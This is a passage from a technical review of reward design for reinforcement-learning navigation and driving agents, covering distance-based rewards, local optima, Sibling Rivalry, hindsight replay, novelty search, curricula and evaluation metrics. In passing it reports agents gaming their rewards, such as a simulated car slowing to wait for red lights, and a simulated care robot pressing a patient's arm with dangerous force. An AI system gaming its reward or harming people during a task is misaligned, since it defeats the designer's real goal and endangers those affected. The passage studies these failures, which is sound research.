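The agent in *Think before Go* has even less information than Song's, with a camera image and a photograph taken at the goal but no coordinates. Its reward is geodesic progress minus 0.01 per step, with bonuses for reaching the goal and facing the right way. The paper reports that such agents tend to turn left and right or backtrack over short distances, especially in ambiguous corridors or after a wrong turn. It attributes this to the distance term, which is "purely local" and has no explicit penalty for redundant movement.

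Oscillating isn't reward hacking here, because the rewards for a step away and a step back cancel out, and the time penalty brings the total to −0.02. The agent probably oscillates because it can't see the quantity that the reward measures. In a corridor where the goal could lie in either direction, a step may give a reward of +0.25 or −0.25. If the agent can't tell such corridors apart, the reward for either direction averages about 0, and the agent has little reason to commit to one.

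*Think before Go* subtracts a penalty from the reward at each step. The penalty is the distance travelled since the last step, in metres, plus 0.02 if the agent is in a 0.25 m cell it has already visited, with the sum multiplied by a weight of 0.2. A step of 0.25 m towards the goal now gives a reward of 0.19 instead of 0.24, and a step away and back gives a total of about −0.12 instead of −0.02.

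The revisit penalty works only as a running total, which is how the paper's main text describes it. The formula in the appendix instead resets the penalty to 0 when the agent enters a new cell. Because the reward uses the *change* in the penalty, this reset would give back the 0.02 the agent had lost.

The table shows results from unfamiliar buildings. SPL (success weighted by path length) is the average score over all episodes, where a successful episode scores the length of the shortest path divided by the length of the path taken, and a failed episode scores 0.

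| Penalty | Success | SPL |
|---|---|---|
| None | 93.36% | 66.21% |
| Revisits only | 91.62% | 70.62% |
| Path length only | 91.43% | 68.13% |
| Both, weight 0.2 | 94.00% | 71.15% |
| Both, weight 1.0 | 71.83% | 65.86% |

The penalty made paths shorter. Of the eight weights tested, all but 1.0 gave a higher SPL than no penalty. The gain in success is less convincing, since weights of 0.1 and 0.3 gave success rates of 91.88% and 90.57%, both lower than the rate without the penalty.

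The formula can explain the collapse at a weight of 1.0. Each metre towards the goal adds 1 to the reward for progress and subtracts 1 for path length, so the reward no longer favours approaching the goal over standing still. The paper's own explanation is that a heavy penalty discourages the agent from backtracking when it needs to correct a mistake.

Even a moderate penalty can hinder learning if it applies from the start of training. An untrained agent makes almost no progress on average but is penalised for every metre it travels, so it may learn to do nothing, much as Morad and colleagues' agent learned to spin because it was safer than searching. *Think before Go* therefore trains with the original reward until the agent makes steady progress, and only then adds the penalty.

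Giving the agent more information also helps. In the same paper, removing the agent's previous actions from its inputs lowered success from 93.4% to 87.7%, with the reward unchanged. Earlier, *Deep Reinforcement Learning based Robot Navigation in Dynamic Environments* (2022) reported that a robot given a progress reward tended to get stuck in local minima, and that including its previous action in the observations helped it choose a different action.

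Robots with only short-range sensors face the same lack of information. *Learn to Navigate Maplessly with Varied LiDAR Configurations* (2020) credits learned policies with escaping "small local-minimum areas" that would trap a potential-field robot. A large pocket is harder, because its end wall may be out of range when the robot enters. In *Sensor-Based Navigation Using Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Gebauer, Dengler and Bennewitz trained an agent that used only its laser scanner and chose its own waypoints. It succeeded more often and took more efficient paths than an agent without waypoints, although the main reward came only on arrival.

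### Vehicles that can't turn on the spot

The proof that geodesic distance has no false minima assumes that the robot can take the next step of the shortest path. A car often can't. Xiong, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Nonholonomic Narrow Dead-End Escape with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained a small simulated car to get out of narrow dead ends. A car with front-wheel steering can't move sideways, and its tightest turning radius is

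R = L / tan δ

where L is the distance between the axles and δ is the largest steering angle. Their car has L = 0.21 m and δ = 0.645 radians, or 37°, so R is about 0.28 m.

This creates a local minimum even on an open floor. Suppose the goal is directly to the car's left, at distance y. If the car drives a short distance s at full lock, it moves about s forwards and s²/(2R) to the left. The square of its distance to the goal then changes by about

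s²(1 − y/R)

If y is less than R, this is positive whether the car drives forward or in reverse, so every small move takes it farther from the goal. Xiong and colleagues count the car as having arrived when it is within 0.2 m of the goal. A car with the goal 0.25 m to its side has therefore not arrived, and it can't get closer without first driving away, as a driver does when parking.

Walls make the problem worse. The shortest path out of a dead end may begin with a turn that the car has no room to make. The car then has to alternate between driving forwards and reversing, and it needs more of these manoeuvres as the space shrinks.

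Xiong and colleagues left distance out of their reward. The car receives 500 for reaching the goal and loses 100 for a collision and 500 for a crash. At each step, it also receives |v| + |ω| + v cos θ, where v is its speed, ω its turning rate and θ the angle between its heading and the direction to the goal. These terms reward moving and turning as well as driving towards the goal.

By this formula, a car circling at full lock and a speed of 1 earns about 4.6 per step. With the paper's γ of 0.99, circling forever has a discounted return of 458, which is more than the car would earn by driving straight to a goal over about 1.5 m away. The paper does not report circling, and its dead ends leave little room for it. The trained policy escaped from a larger share of these dead ends than the classical planners did.

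### Measuring distance in time

Another option is to measure how long the robot would take to reach the goal, given how it can move. Lyu and Chen (2019), in *TTR-Based Reward for Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Model Priors*, call this the *time-to-reach* function, φ. For a car, φ depends on both position and heading, so two cars in the same place can have very different values. A car that can only drive forwards and has just passed its goal is still very close to it, but must drive a full circle to return, which is 1.75 m at a turning radius of 0.28 m.

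Lyu and Chen compute φ by solving a differential equation with φ = 0 at the goal. The equation requires that φ falls by one second per second under the best control. This is the continuous counterpart of the numbers on the grid, where some move always lowers the distance by one. For the car, the calculation took 5 seconds. The amount of computation grows quickly with the number of variables and is normally impractical above five, so for a drone with six, they split the problem into smaller parts, which took 90 seconds to solve.

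The reward was −φ at each ordinary step, 1,000 at the goal and −400 for a collision. Lyu and Chen compared it with a sparse reward and with straight-line distance plus the error in the robot's angle, which they gave four weights. They used the learning algorithms PPO, TRPO and DDPG, with five runs each.

In the car task, the robot had to reach a point among obstacles and face within 0.3 radians of a given direction. The time-to-reach reward mostly gave success rates above 90% with all three algorithms. The sparse reward did poorly with PPO, and the distance reward did poorly with DDPG. Some weights for the angle worked well, but designers have to find them by trial and error for each task. In the drone task, the time-to-reach reward raised the success rate above 90% after about 90,000 steps with every algorithm.

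These results do not show that time-to-reach gets robots out of pockets. Lyu and Chen solved an equation without obstacles, so φ accounts for turning but not for walls. On the small map, φ would still lead a car into the dead end. Lyu and Chen note that the reward can be extended to include obstacles, which would remove both kinds of false minimum but would again require a map.

### Rewards from a planner's roadmap

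A grid becomes impractical in spaces with many dimensions, so a planner can use a *roadmap* instead. The planner picks random points in the free space and joins nearby points whenever the straight line between them is clear. Dijkstra's algorithm then computes each point's distance to the goal along the roadmap.

An earlier method, described in *Mobile Robot Path Planning in Dynamic Environments through Globally Guided Reinforcement Learning* (2020), uses a single planned path. The robot earns reward when it reaches a cell on the path, in proportion to the number of path cells it has advanced. Those cells then give no further reward. The robot may leave the path to avoid a moving obstacle, and when it rejoins, it receives the same total reward as if it had followed the path to that cell. If it strays so far that it can no longer see any path cell, the training episode ends.

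In *Bridging Deep Reinforcement Learning and Motion Planning for Model-Free Navigation*, Luo and Cai (2025) extend the guidance to the whole roadmap. The agent receives a small reward whenever it reaches a point with a lower roadmap distance than any before, and a much larger one at the goal. The agent's state includes the lowest distance reached so far, which makes the reward Markov.

Rewarding the agent only for new record-low distances works better with geodesic distance than with straight-line distance. On the small map, an agent that walks from S to (−2,0) has a record geodesic distance of 11, set at (−5,0). On its way out of the pocket, it earns its next reward at (−5,1), where the distance is 10. With straight-line distance, it would earn no further reward until it was one move from the goal.

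Luo and Cai also claim that their reward leaves the best policies unchanged, but their proof has a gap. The potential they construct is high only immediately after a new record. Differences in this potential would reward the first of several records in a row, add nothing for the others, and penalize the agent when the streak ended. The actual reward adds a bonus for every record and never subtracts one, so it could favour a route that passes more roadmap points, although the large goal reward limits this effect.

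They tested the reward in two mazes. A simulated drone had to fly to the top of a block of 4×4×4 rooms with one passage between floors, and a ground robot had to cross a 12×12 maze. The other rewards were a simple distance reward, two curiosity rewards, and a reward based on one planned path. Over 200 trials with the trained policies:

- When every planned path was passable, the roadmap and single-path rewards both reached 100% success, and the others reached 0%.
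- When some planned paths were blocked, the roadmap reward stayed near 100%, and the single-path reward also fell to 0%.

Once the path is blocked, the single-path reward is effectively sparse, while the roadmap still provides rewards along other routes. The comparison with curiosity is less informative because the curiosity-driven agents had no map. The method needs a well-connected roadmap and a new search for each new goal, and Luo and Cai did not test it on a real robot.

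### Learning the distance

If there is no map, the agent can estimate distances from its own experience. Jiang and Qin (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning with Goal-Distance Gradient*, train a network D(s, g) to estimate the fewest steps from state s to goal g. After each step from s to s′, training moves the estimate D(s, g) towards

1 + D(s′, g)

with D(g, g) fixed at 0. Without this fixed point, the estimates could keep growing, because every step adds 1. A second network predicts the state that each action leads to, and the policy learns to choose actions whose predicted next state has the lowest D.

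On the small map, this can undo a trap. Suppose the estimates start as the straight-line distances, so (−2,0) has 2 and its free neighbours have 3. No move from (−2,0) leads to a cell with an estimate below 3, so repeated updates raise its own estimate to 4. The neighbours' estimates are now too low and rise in turn. If the agent keeps moving around the pocket, the estimates there continue to rise until the way out looks shorter than staying.

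Jiang and Qin tested their method on a map with a similar trap. The agent could reach the trap in at most 10 moves but needed more than 80 to reach the goal. They compared four agents:

- DDPG with distance as a negative reward went into the trap and stayed there.
- DDPG with a sparse reward kept exploring but never got closer to the goal than the trap.
- Goal-Distance Gradient went into the trap early in training, then left it and learned to reach the goal.
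- Goal-Distance Gradient with an added search for *bridge points*, or stopovers, did equally well.

The experiment covers one map and doesn't isolate the benefit of the new method. As Jiang and Qin point out, D is the negative of the ordinary value function for a reward of −1 per step. DDPG with that reward would have been a closer comparison than DDPG with a reward only on arrival.

Bridge points made a difference on a larger map laid out like city streets, where the agent had to get round as many as nine obstacles. The search looks for a point b with

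D(s, b) + D(b, g) < D(s, g)

and makes it a temporary goal. If the distances were exact, no such point could exist, because a stopover can't shorten a shortest path. Finding one means that at least one of the three estimates is wrong, often because the agent has not yet learned a good route. Success settled at about 0.8 with bridge points and 0.5 without them. DDPG and the method that relabels failed attempts as successes both stayed at about 0.2.

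Recent work still measures distance in steps. *ChronoSRL* (2026) learns the number of time steps to a goal and counts violations of other preferences, such as smooth movement, as extra time. A step with penalty c counts as 1 + λc steps, where λ is a weight. With λ = 1, ten steps that include four jerky ones with a penalty of 0.5 each count as twelve. Since the penalties can't be negative, every loop adds at least its own length to the total, so this form of shaping can't create a loop that benefits the agent.

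The table compares the distance measures in this section with straight-line distance.

| Measure | Information needed | False minima removed | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight-line distance | Positions of agent and goal | None | Traps at walls and in pockets |
| Geodesic distance | Accurate map during training | All those caused by walls, if the robot can move in any direction | Turning limits; mistakes in the map; oscillation when the agent can't tell which way is shorter |
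| Time-to-reach, as Lyu and Chen computed it | Model of how the robot moves | Those caused by turning limits | Walls; differences between the model and the real robot |
| Roadmap distance | Map or collision checker, and a search for each goal | Those caused by walls, if the roadmap is well connected | Turning limits; thinly sampled areas; unexpected blockages |
| Learned step distance | Enough experience of the environment | All, if the estimates are accurate | Wrong estimates early in training and in places the agent has rarely visited |

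## Training past a local optimum

A designer without a map can't measure the distance around walls, and may have to train with a distance that is misleading in places. If reaching the goal still earns the most reward, changing how the agent trains may get it past the local optima.

### How training settles in a trap

Trott and colleagues described a simple example in 2019, in which an agent takes five steps along a bent, ring-shaped track. Its reward depends only on where it stops, as with reward B on the small map. No stopping place earns more than the goal, but the agent's end points still cluster where the track bends away, and they stay there.

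Episodes that end near the trap earn more than average, so after each update the next batch contains more of them. Trott and colleagues call a local optimum *stable* if every policy that starts close enough to it ends up there.

Suppose that on the small map, an agent that usually stops at (−2,0) sometimes leaves the pocket, and that its failed attempts end at the outer corner (−5,3). Reward B is −8 there and 1 at the goal. If a fraction q of its attempts reach the goal, leaving earns q − 8(1 − q) on average, which beats the −2 for staying only if q is above two thirds. The agent therefore has to be good at the detour before it gains anything by trying it, but it needs to practise the detour to become good at it. Under a sparse reward, staying earns 0 and leaving earns q on average, so even a rare success favours leaving.

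The agent also explores less as training proceeds. An untrained agent that picks each of the four moves with probability 0.25 makes a given sequence of six moves about once in 4,000 tries. If training lowers the probability of each move away from the goal to 0.05, the six moves from (−2,0) to the outer corner occur about once in 64 million tries. A common countermeasure is an *entropy bonus*, which rewards the policy for staying random. Trott and colleagues used one in their maze, but PPO with the distance reward still never reached the goal.

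Training can settle like this even where the distance has no local minimum. In another of their tasks, the agent moves over a 13×13 grid of pixels that start switched off, and has to copy a picture by switching pixels on. The distance is the number of wrong pixels, and the agent can finish the picture without ever increasing it. But if the picture has 20 lit pixels, for example, switching on a random pixel increases the distance about seven times in eight. The PPO agent quickly learned to stop switching pixels on and made no further progress. An agent trained with DQN, a version of Q-learning that uses a neural network, gradually learned the task. It had to take some random actions throughout training, and it received the distance reward at every step.

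### Turning the trap into an anti-goal

On the track, Trott and colleagues first solved the problem by hand. They changed the reward for an episode that ends at s to

- 1 on arrival
- min(0, d(s, ḡ) − d(s, g)) otherwise

where g is the goal and ḡ is an *anti-goal*, a place the agent should avoid. With the anti-goal at the trap, the agent quickly learned to reach the goal.

The triangle inequality explains why this works. Going from s to the goal through ḡ is never shorter than going straight there, so d(s, ḡ) − d(s, g) is always at least −d(ḡ, g). An episode that ends at the anti-goal gets exactly −d(ḡ, g), so no ending can earn less than stopping in the trap.

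The table applies the formula to the detour on the small map, with (−2,0) as the anti-goal. This example is not from the paper.

| Episode ends at | (−2,0) | (−5,0) | (−5,3) | (−2,3) | (−1,3) | (0,3) | (0,0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance reward | −2 | −5 | −8 | −5 | −4 | −3 | 1 |
| Reward with anti-goal | −2 | −2 | −2 | −2 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The anti-goal replaces a local optimum six units deep with a flat reward that rises at the end of the wall. An agent that leaves the pocket and fails loses no reward, so leaving is worthwhile however rarely it succeeds. The agent still has to reach that rise by chance, ten moves into the detour, and beyond the wall the reward is 0 everywhere except at the goal.

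A hand-picked anti-goal only works if the designer knows where the trap is, and it may create new traps elsewhere. Trott and colleagues therefore let the agent's own behaviour choose it. Their method, *Sibling Rivalry*, repeats four steps:

1. Run two episodes with the current policy, from the same start to the same goal.
2. Recalculate the reward of each episode, using the other's end point as its anti-goal.
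3. Keep the episode that ended farther from the goal. Keep the closer one only if it reached the goal or if the two end points are within a threshold ε of each other.
4. Update the policy with the episodes that remain.

If the policy has settled in a trap, most episodes end there, so the trap is usually the anti-goal. On the small map, two episodes that both stop at (−2,0) each earn −2. If one ends at the outer corner instead, it still earns −2, but the episode that stops at (−2,0) now earns 0 because its anti-goal is far away. Learning from both would favour staying in the pocket, so the episode that ended closer to the goal is left out. The end points are six moves apart, which is more than ε = 5, so the agent learns only from the episode that left the pocket.

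When one of the two episodes reaches the goal, the goal becomes the other episode's anti-goal. The two distances in the formula are then equal, so the other episode earns 0 if it fails. As the agent improves, its reward therefore turns into the ordinary sparse reward of 1 for reaching the goal and 0 otherwise.

The learned estimate of the return receives the anti-goal as an input, but the policy doesn't, so the trained agent can run without a sibling. The method needs complete episodes before each update. It also assumes that the designer can start two episodes in the same place, but sharing a start doesn't seem to matter much. With separately chosen starts, the agent learned the maze faster and the pixel task about as well.

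### Results in mazes, and the threshold

Trott and colleagues compared Sibling Rivalry with methods for sparse rewards in two mazes. The point maze is a 10×10 square with exactly one route between any two places. The agent knows its own coordinates and the goal's but can't see the walls. In the ant maze, a simulated four-legged robot has to get from one end of a U-shaped corridor to the other. One policy chooses a nearby subgoal every 20 steps, and another walks the robot there. The comparison concerns only the policy that chooses subgoals. The table gives the number of runs, out of five, in which each method found the goal.

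| Method | Reward | Point maze | Ant maze |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | Distance | 0 | 0 |
| PPO with Sibling Rivalry | Distance with anti-goals | 5 | 5 |
| Hindsight experience replay | Sparse | 1 | 3 |
| PPO with curiosity | Sparse plus a bonus for surprise | 1 | 2 |

The three hindsight replay runs that found the goal in the ant maze never reached it reliably. Five runs are few, but 5 against 0 with the same algorithm and the same distance is a clear difference. The ant maze was also harder here than in earlier work because all the goals were at the far end. Trott and colleagues say the task is considerably easier when an agent can practise on nearer goals first.

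They also tested how the severity of the trap affects the method, using straight corridors and U-shaped mazes of increasing length. In the longest U, nearly every point is farther from the goal than the trap is. Sibling Rivalry still did fairly well, but only with a carefully chosen ε, and the range of values that worked shrank as the distance became more misleading. In the longest corridor, where getting closer to the goal is real progress, every ε they tested worked.

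The point-maze experiments used thresholds from 0 to 10. With a low threshold, the agent learns mostly from whichever episode did worse, so its end points spread out and it progresses slowly towards the goal. With a high threshold, it also learns from the episodes that end closer to the goal, and it got stuck in the corridor at the top of the maze, as it had with plain PPO. The agent solved the maze only with thresholds in between. A designer who doesn't know how deep the local optima are will have to try several thresholds.

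### Treating failures as successes

*Hindsight Experience Replay* (Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) introduced a method of the same name that avoids distance rewards. An episode that ends at (−2,0) fails to reach G, but it would have succeeded if the goal had been (−2,0). The agent therefore stores each move at least twice, once with the original goal and once with a place it reached as the goal, and recalculates the reward for the new goal. The policy takes the goal as an input, so what it learns about one goal can help it reach others.

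This requires an *off-policy* algorithm, which can learn from actions chosen by an older policy or in pursuit of a different goal. Examples include DQN and, for continuous actions, DDPG. PPO is not off-policy because it learns only from fresh episodes of its current policy.

Hindsight replay can improve learning substantially. In a toy task, the agent had to turn one string of bits into another by flipping one bit at a time, and it received a reward of −1 for every step until the strings matched. DQN alone learned this for strings of up to 13 bits, which have 8,192 possible settings. With hindsight replay, it learned the task for 50 bits, which have about 10¹⁵ possible settings. On three simulated robot-arm tasks (pushing a box, sliding a puck, and picking up a box and placing it), DDPG alone solved none, while DDPG with hindsight replay solved all three almost perfectly.

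Andrychowicz and colleagues then replaced the sparse reward with rewards of the form

λ|g − s|ᵖ − |g − s′|ᵖ

where s and s′ are the positions of the object before and after the move. With λ = 0 this is a level reward, and with λ = 1 it is a progress reward. Neither DDPG nor DDPG with hindsight replay solved any of the three tasks with any version. Rescaling the distances, clipping large ones and rewarding the gripper for approaching the object didn't help either.

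They suggest two causes. The distance reward adds up over the whole episode, whereas success depends only on where the box is at the end. The reward also penalizes clumsy attempts to move the box, and some of their agents learned not to touch it at all. Arithmetic supports the second cause. A push of length s in a random direction raises the squared distance to the target by s² on average, so an arm that can't yet steer the box earns more reward on average by leaving it alone. This is the same trap as in the pixel task, and relabelling the goal doesn't remove it, because random pushes are bad on average for any target the box hasn't already reached.

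In navigation, the weak point of hindsight replay is generalizing from places the agent has reached to the place it should reach. Trott and colleagues attribute its failures in the point maze to this. The same failure could occur on the small map. Most early episodes there end inside the pocket or near the start, where an agent usually reaches a goal to its right by moving right. If the network extends this rule to G, the agent will walk to (−2,0), even without a distance reward.

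### Rewarding new places

Another approach rewards the agent for reaching unfamiliar states. The simplest version bases the reward on visit counts. Andrychowicz and colleagues tested a bonus of α/√N, where N is the number of times the agent has been in a state and α sets the size of the bonus. The bonus for the hundredth visit is a tenth of the bonus for the first, so an agent gets less and less for staying in a dead end. Of the three robot-arm tasks, the bonus produced some progress only on sliding the puck.

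Where exact states rarely repeat, a learned model can replace the counts. The curiosity bonus in the table rewards actions whose results a prediction network gets wrong. Trott and colleagues also tried a related bonus, random network distillation, but the agent never found the goal in the point maze. Curiosity and hindsight replay both failed in the longest corridor and the longest U. The corridor failure is more surprising because the corridor has no trap and the agent only has to go far enough. Luo and Cai's curiosity rewards later failed in larger mazes too.

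These bonuses don't depend on where the goal is, so a misleading distance doesn't affect them, but the agent may have to explore most of the environment before it finds the goal. The bit-flipping task has too many states to visit. Trott and colleagues also tested a bonus for each new region the agent entered during an episode. This helped it find the goal, but an agent can enter many regions without doing anything useful for the task. Morad and colleagues' exploration bonus has the same drawback. Sibling Rivalry solved both mazes more consistently, though it needed slightly more experience.

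The most radical version, used in Lehman and Stanley's *Abandoning Objectives* (2011), drops the goal from the reward completely. Its evolutionary method, *novelty search*, keeps a population of small neural networks instead of adjusting one policy step by step. Each network steers a simulated robot through a maze. A network's novelty score is the average distance from where its robot stopped to the nearest stopping places of other robots, including an archive of unusual past stopping places. The method makes slightly altered copies of the highest-scoring networks, and these replace others in the population. A network whose robot stops in the same dead end as many before it gets a low score, however close the dead end is to the goal.

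Lehman and Stanley compared this with the usual approach of scoring each robot by how close to the goal it stopped, and with picking the parents at random. The table shows how many runs produced a robot that solved the maze.

| Score | Medium maze | Hard maze | Hard maze with two outer walls removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closeness to the goal | 40 of 40 | 3 of 40 | 2 of 100 |
| Novelty | 40 of 40 | 39 of 40 | 5 of 100 |
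| Random | 21 of 40 | 4 of 40 | – |

In the hard maze, a robot has to pass through areas much farther from the goal before reaching it, and scoring by distance was no better than choosing at random. In the medium maze, scoring by distance worked but was slow, needing about 56,000 trials on average, compared with 18,000 when scoring by novelty.

Novelty search fails when two outer walls are removed (last column), because a robot can drive off into empty space and stop somewhere new every time without learning anything about the maze. The method therefore suits enclosed environments, where the robot eventually runs out of new places that are easy to reach. A designer also has to decide what counts as new. Here it was the robot's final position, which is also what matters for reaching a goal.

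Researchers have since applied novelty search to many other problems with misleading objectives. Sibling Rivalry can be seen as a small-scale relative of novelty search, since it also lowers an episode's reward for ending where another one did. But it compares an episode with only one other, and its reward still includes the distance to the goal.

### Starting near the goal

An agent can also avoid a long search if its first episodes start close to the goal. Andrychowicz and colleagues relied on this in the pick-and-place task, where half of the training episodes began with the box already in the gripper. They later found these starts unnecessary if they placed some of the targets on the table.

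Ivanovic, Harrison and colleagues (2018), in *BaRC*, turned the idea into a systematic method for simulated robots. It uses a rough model of how the robot moves to calculate a *backward reachable set*, which contains every state from which the robot could get to a given state within a short time. Training then goes as follows:

1. Start with a state at the goal and calculate its backward reachable set.
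2. Train the policy from random states in this set, mixed with some earlier starting states so that it doesn't forget them.
3. When the policy succeeds from enough of the starts, calculate the backward reachable set of the states it has mastered and repeat.

On the small map, the starts would spread in the order that the flood from the goal numbered the cells. An agent starting at (−2,0) would be one move from a cell where it has already learned to reach the goal. Choosing at random, it would make the right move one time in four, and it would no longer have to find all fourteen moves by chance. The break-even rate of two thirds would no longer be an obstacle either, because the agent would have practised the rest of the detour before starting in the pocket.

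Ivanovic and colleagues used PPO in two tests. In one, a simulated car had to reach a point with the right speed and heading. They measured progress by starting the car from 100 positions behind the goal. With their curriculum, all five runs succeeded from more than 95% of these positions in under 30 rounds. PPO alone earned almost no reward. An earlier curriculum by Florensa and colleagues, which finds new starts by taking random actions from old ones, reached the goal from 20 to 40% of the positions.

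In the other test, a drone had to fly past obstacles to a corner of a room. It received a reward of 1,000 for arriving and a small penalty for thrust. The penalty for a collision equaled that for a whole episode at full thrust. PPO learned to hover in place. Ivanovic and colleagues then added a penalty for the squared distance to the goal, and the drone hovered slightly closer to it, just below an obstacle. With the curriculum, the drone learned within four to eight rounds to reach the goal every time, though each round took two to three times as long as with PPO alone. The curriculum with random starts never learned to avoid collisions, because random actions soon put a drone out of control.

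To use the method, the designer has to be able to place the robot in any state, such as halfway round a wall at a given speed. That is easy in a simulator but rarely possible with a real robot. The designer also has to know the goal region and have an approximate model, although the method still worked when the model didn't quite match the simulator.

Other curricula change the environment instead of the starting point. *A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a PPO driving agent trained in five stages, from simplified conditions to dense city traffic. For navigation around walls, an easier environment could teach the wrong habit. An agent that first practised on the small map without the wall would learn to walk straight right, and that habit would take it into the pocket once the wall was back.

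### Simple and complex rewards at scale

The methods so far appeared between 2011 and 2019, when training runs were usually small. In *CaRL*, Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues (2025) found a case where a larger batch made results much worse, although a larger run might be expected to escape a trap more easily. They trained PPO to drive routes of one to two kilometres through traffic in the CARLA driving simulator, and compared two rewards.

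The complex reward comes from Roach, a popular earlier PPO driving agent. It adds up terms for how closely the car's speed, position and direction match values calculated by hand-written rules. The simple reward at each step is

RC × p₁ × p₂ × … − T

where RC is the percentage of the route the car completed in that step. Each p is a factor between 0 and 1 that lowers the reward during a minor violation, such as speeding. A serious violation ends the episode, and T is 1 if the car hit something or ran a red light. This is still a frequent reward, unlike a sparse one. It is a form of progress reward, measured along a route that a planner has already worked out, so it has no pockets of the kind that straight-line distance creates.

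The table gives the average and standard deviation of the driving score over five training runs. The score is the percentage of the route completed, reduced for every violation. The batch size is the number of steps PPO averages over for each policy update.

| Reward | Batch of 256 | Batch of 1,024 |
|---|---|---|
| Complex | 34 ± 7 | 2 ± 2 |
| Simple | 21 ± 11 | 38 ± 3 |

With the complex reward and the large batch, the car learned to stay where it was on many routes. A parked car is in the right position and points in the right direction, so it earns reward for both and loses only on speed. A car that starts moving before it can steer risks losing the position and direction rewards. By the end of training, the agent had begun to accelerate but had not yet learned to steer. Jaeger and colleagues call this a local minimum, meaning a local optimum of learning. As with the detour, the car has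 to drive fairly well before driving earns more reward than staying parked.

They hypothesize that batch size matters because averaging over more steps smooths the updates. Averaging over four times as many independent samples halves the random error, and with less randomness, training is less likely to escape a local optimum. Another possible explanation is that the policy had too few updates. They enlarged the batch by collecting four times as much experience before each round of updates, so if the total amount of experience stayed the same, the policy had only a quarter as many updates. That would fit an agent that was just starting to move when training stopped. But the simple reward improved under the same change, so a lack of updates can't be the whole explanation.

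A second problem with the complex reward is that it gives the car points for standing still at a red light, and lights in CARLA are red most of the time. Some agents learned to wait through the short green phase for the next red one. In many runs, the agents eventually stopped doing this but still slowed down as they approached a green light, presumably to catch the next red. The long wait looks like a failed search, since further training removed it. The slowing down looks more like reward hacking, because it persisted to the end of training and the formula does reward stopping at red lights. Neither behavior can earn anything under the simple reward, because the whole route is worth 100 points and waiting adds none.

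With the smaller batch size, the simple reward did worse than the complex one, which agrees with earlier reports that simple rewards give too little guidance in traffic. The simple reward did better only with larger batches, which let Jaeger and colleagues spread training over many simulators. With 300 million steps and a batch of 16,384, the agent reached a driving score of 64, compared with 31 for a similar agent trained for 10 million steps. Roach scored 22 on the same test. The gap between 22 and 64 overstates the effect of the reward, because Roach was trained for 10 million steps with its original settings, and better settings alone raised its score to 34. A rule-based planner with inside information about the test scenarios scored highest, at 73.

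They then used almost the same reward in nuPlan, a simulator based on recorded traffic, where every episode lasts 15 seconds even if the car finishes its route early. To keep the car driving safely after it finishes, they added a constant bonus for every moment without a serious violation. A bonus for staying alive often encourages stalling, but here driving slowly can't lengthen the episode, so the car earns no extra bonus by waiting.

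The simple reward's success may depend on PPO, which adds up the rewards that actually followed an action. Jaeger and colleagues suspect that methods based on Q-learning, which rely on estimates one step ahead, would find it harder to learn from this reward, but they didn't test any. All their agents received perfect information about the surrounding traffic, and none drove a real car.

The simple reward also penalizes crashes lightly. Ignoring discounting and minor violations, a car that crashes halfway earns 50 − 1 = 49 and a parked car earns 0, so this reward fails the same check as seven of the ten that Knox and colleagues examined. Jaeger and colleagues kept the penalty small so that an untrained car would not learn to stay parked. The main deterrent to crashing is losing the reward for the rest of the route, which shrinks as the car drives. With 2% of the route left, a crash loses the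 car only 3 points out of 100. The driving score instead applies its collision penalty to the whole route, so a late crash lowers it far more. A complete route without violations earns the highest reward and the highest score, but the two can rank imperfect drives differently.

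## Judging the trained agent and repairing the reward

When the average return per episode rises during training, the agent is earning more of the reward as written, but it isn't necessarily getting better at reaching the goal. Under reward A on the small map, the curve of average return rises when the agent learns to walk to (−2,0), which earns 4, and rises again when it learns to pace there, which earns 52. If the agent later learned to go to the goal instead, the curve would fall to 19. Under reward B, the curve climbs to −2 and flattens, which doesn't show whether the agent has found the best policy or got stuck.

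Benchmark scores have the same weakness if they come from a hand-written formula. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) tests systems in which a language model writes a reward, trains an agent on it and revises the reward after seeing the results. Of 67 policies trained to control a simulated humanoid, nine scored above 75% on the benchmark's own reward. The two raters, both co-authors, judged all nine policies' movements unnatural.

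### Measures to log apart from reward

The *arrival rate*, the share of test episodes in which the agent reaches the goal, needs an exact definition of arrival. *What does really matter in image goal navigation?* (Monaci, Weinzaepfel and Wolf, 2025) trains agents to find the spot from which someone took a photograph. An episode succeeds only if the agent chooses to stop within 1 m of that spot and within 1,000 steps, so driving through the right place without stopping is a failure.

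The usual measure of path efficiency is SPL, the success weighted by path length introduced earlier. Its formula is

SPL = (1/N) Σ Sᵢ × ℓᵢ* / max(ℓᵢ, ℓᵢ*)

Here N is the number of episodes, Sᵢ is 1 if episode i succeeds and 0 if it fails, ℓᵢ is the length of the agent's path, and ℓᵢ* is the length of the shortest one. Four episodes from S on the small map might look like this:

| Episode | Path length | Score |
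|---|---|---|
| Takes a shortest path | 12 | 1 |
| Walks to (−2,0), then takes the detour to the goal | 18 | 0.67 |
| Wanders, then arrives | 24 | 0.5 |
| Paces at (−2,0) until time runs out | 96 or more | 0 |

The arrival rate is 75% and the SPL is 0.54. SPL measures distance but not time, so an agent that reaches (0,1) by the shortest route, bumps into the wall 88 times and enters the goal on the last of its 100 moves still scores 1. Logging the number of steps until arrival reveals this stalling.

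The evaluation should count collisions separately, because an agent that scrapes along every wall can still reach the goal by a short path. Where contact could hurt someone, the log should also include its force. In *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, a simulated care robot scored well at scratching a patient's itch, but at one point it pressed on the arm with more than 3 kilonewtons of force, enough to cause severe pain. Watching videos is a poor substitute for logging collisions and force. When raters judged from videos whether a task was complete, their judgments correlated with the benchmark score at 0.78 on a set of robot-arm tasks, but at only 0.36 on the care tasks.

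The final distance to the goal shows how far failed episodes got. It should be the geodesic distance, because straight-line distance makes an agent stuck at (−2,0) look close to success. Averages can also mislead, for example when half the episodes end at the goal and half at (−2,0). The average straight-line distance is then 1, although no episode ended one cell from the goal.

A map of where episodes end avoids this. A cluster at (−2,0) suggests a trap, a cluster at (0,1) suggests hovering, and a wide scatter suggests an agent that wanders until time runs out. The designer should also record how each episode ended. Monaci and colleagues, for example, separate timeouts from stops in the wrong place.

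### Comparing the agent with a scripted path

To tell a faulty reward from a failed search, the designer can compare the trained agent's return with that of a simple script:

1. Write a script that takes the agent to the goal by a good route. On a grid, the geodesic distances give such a route from every start.
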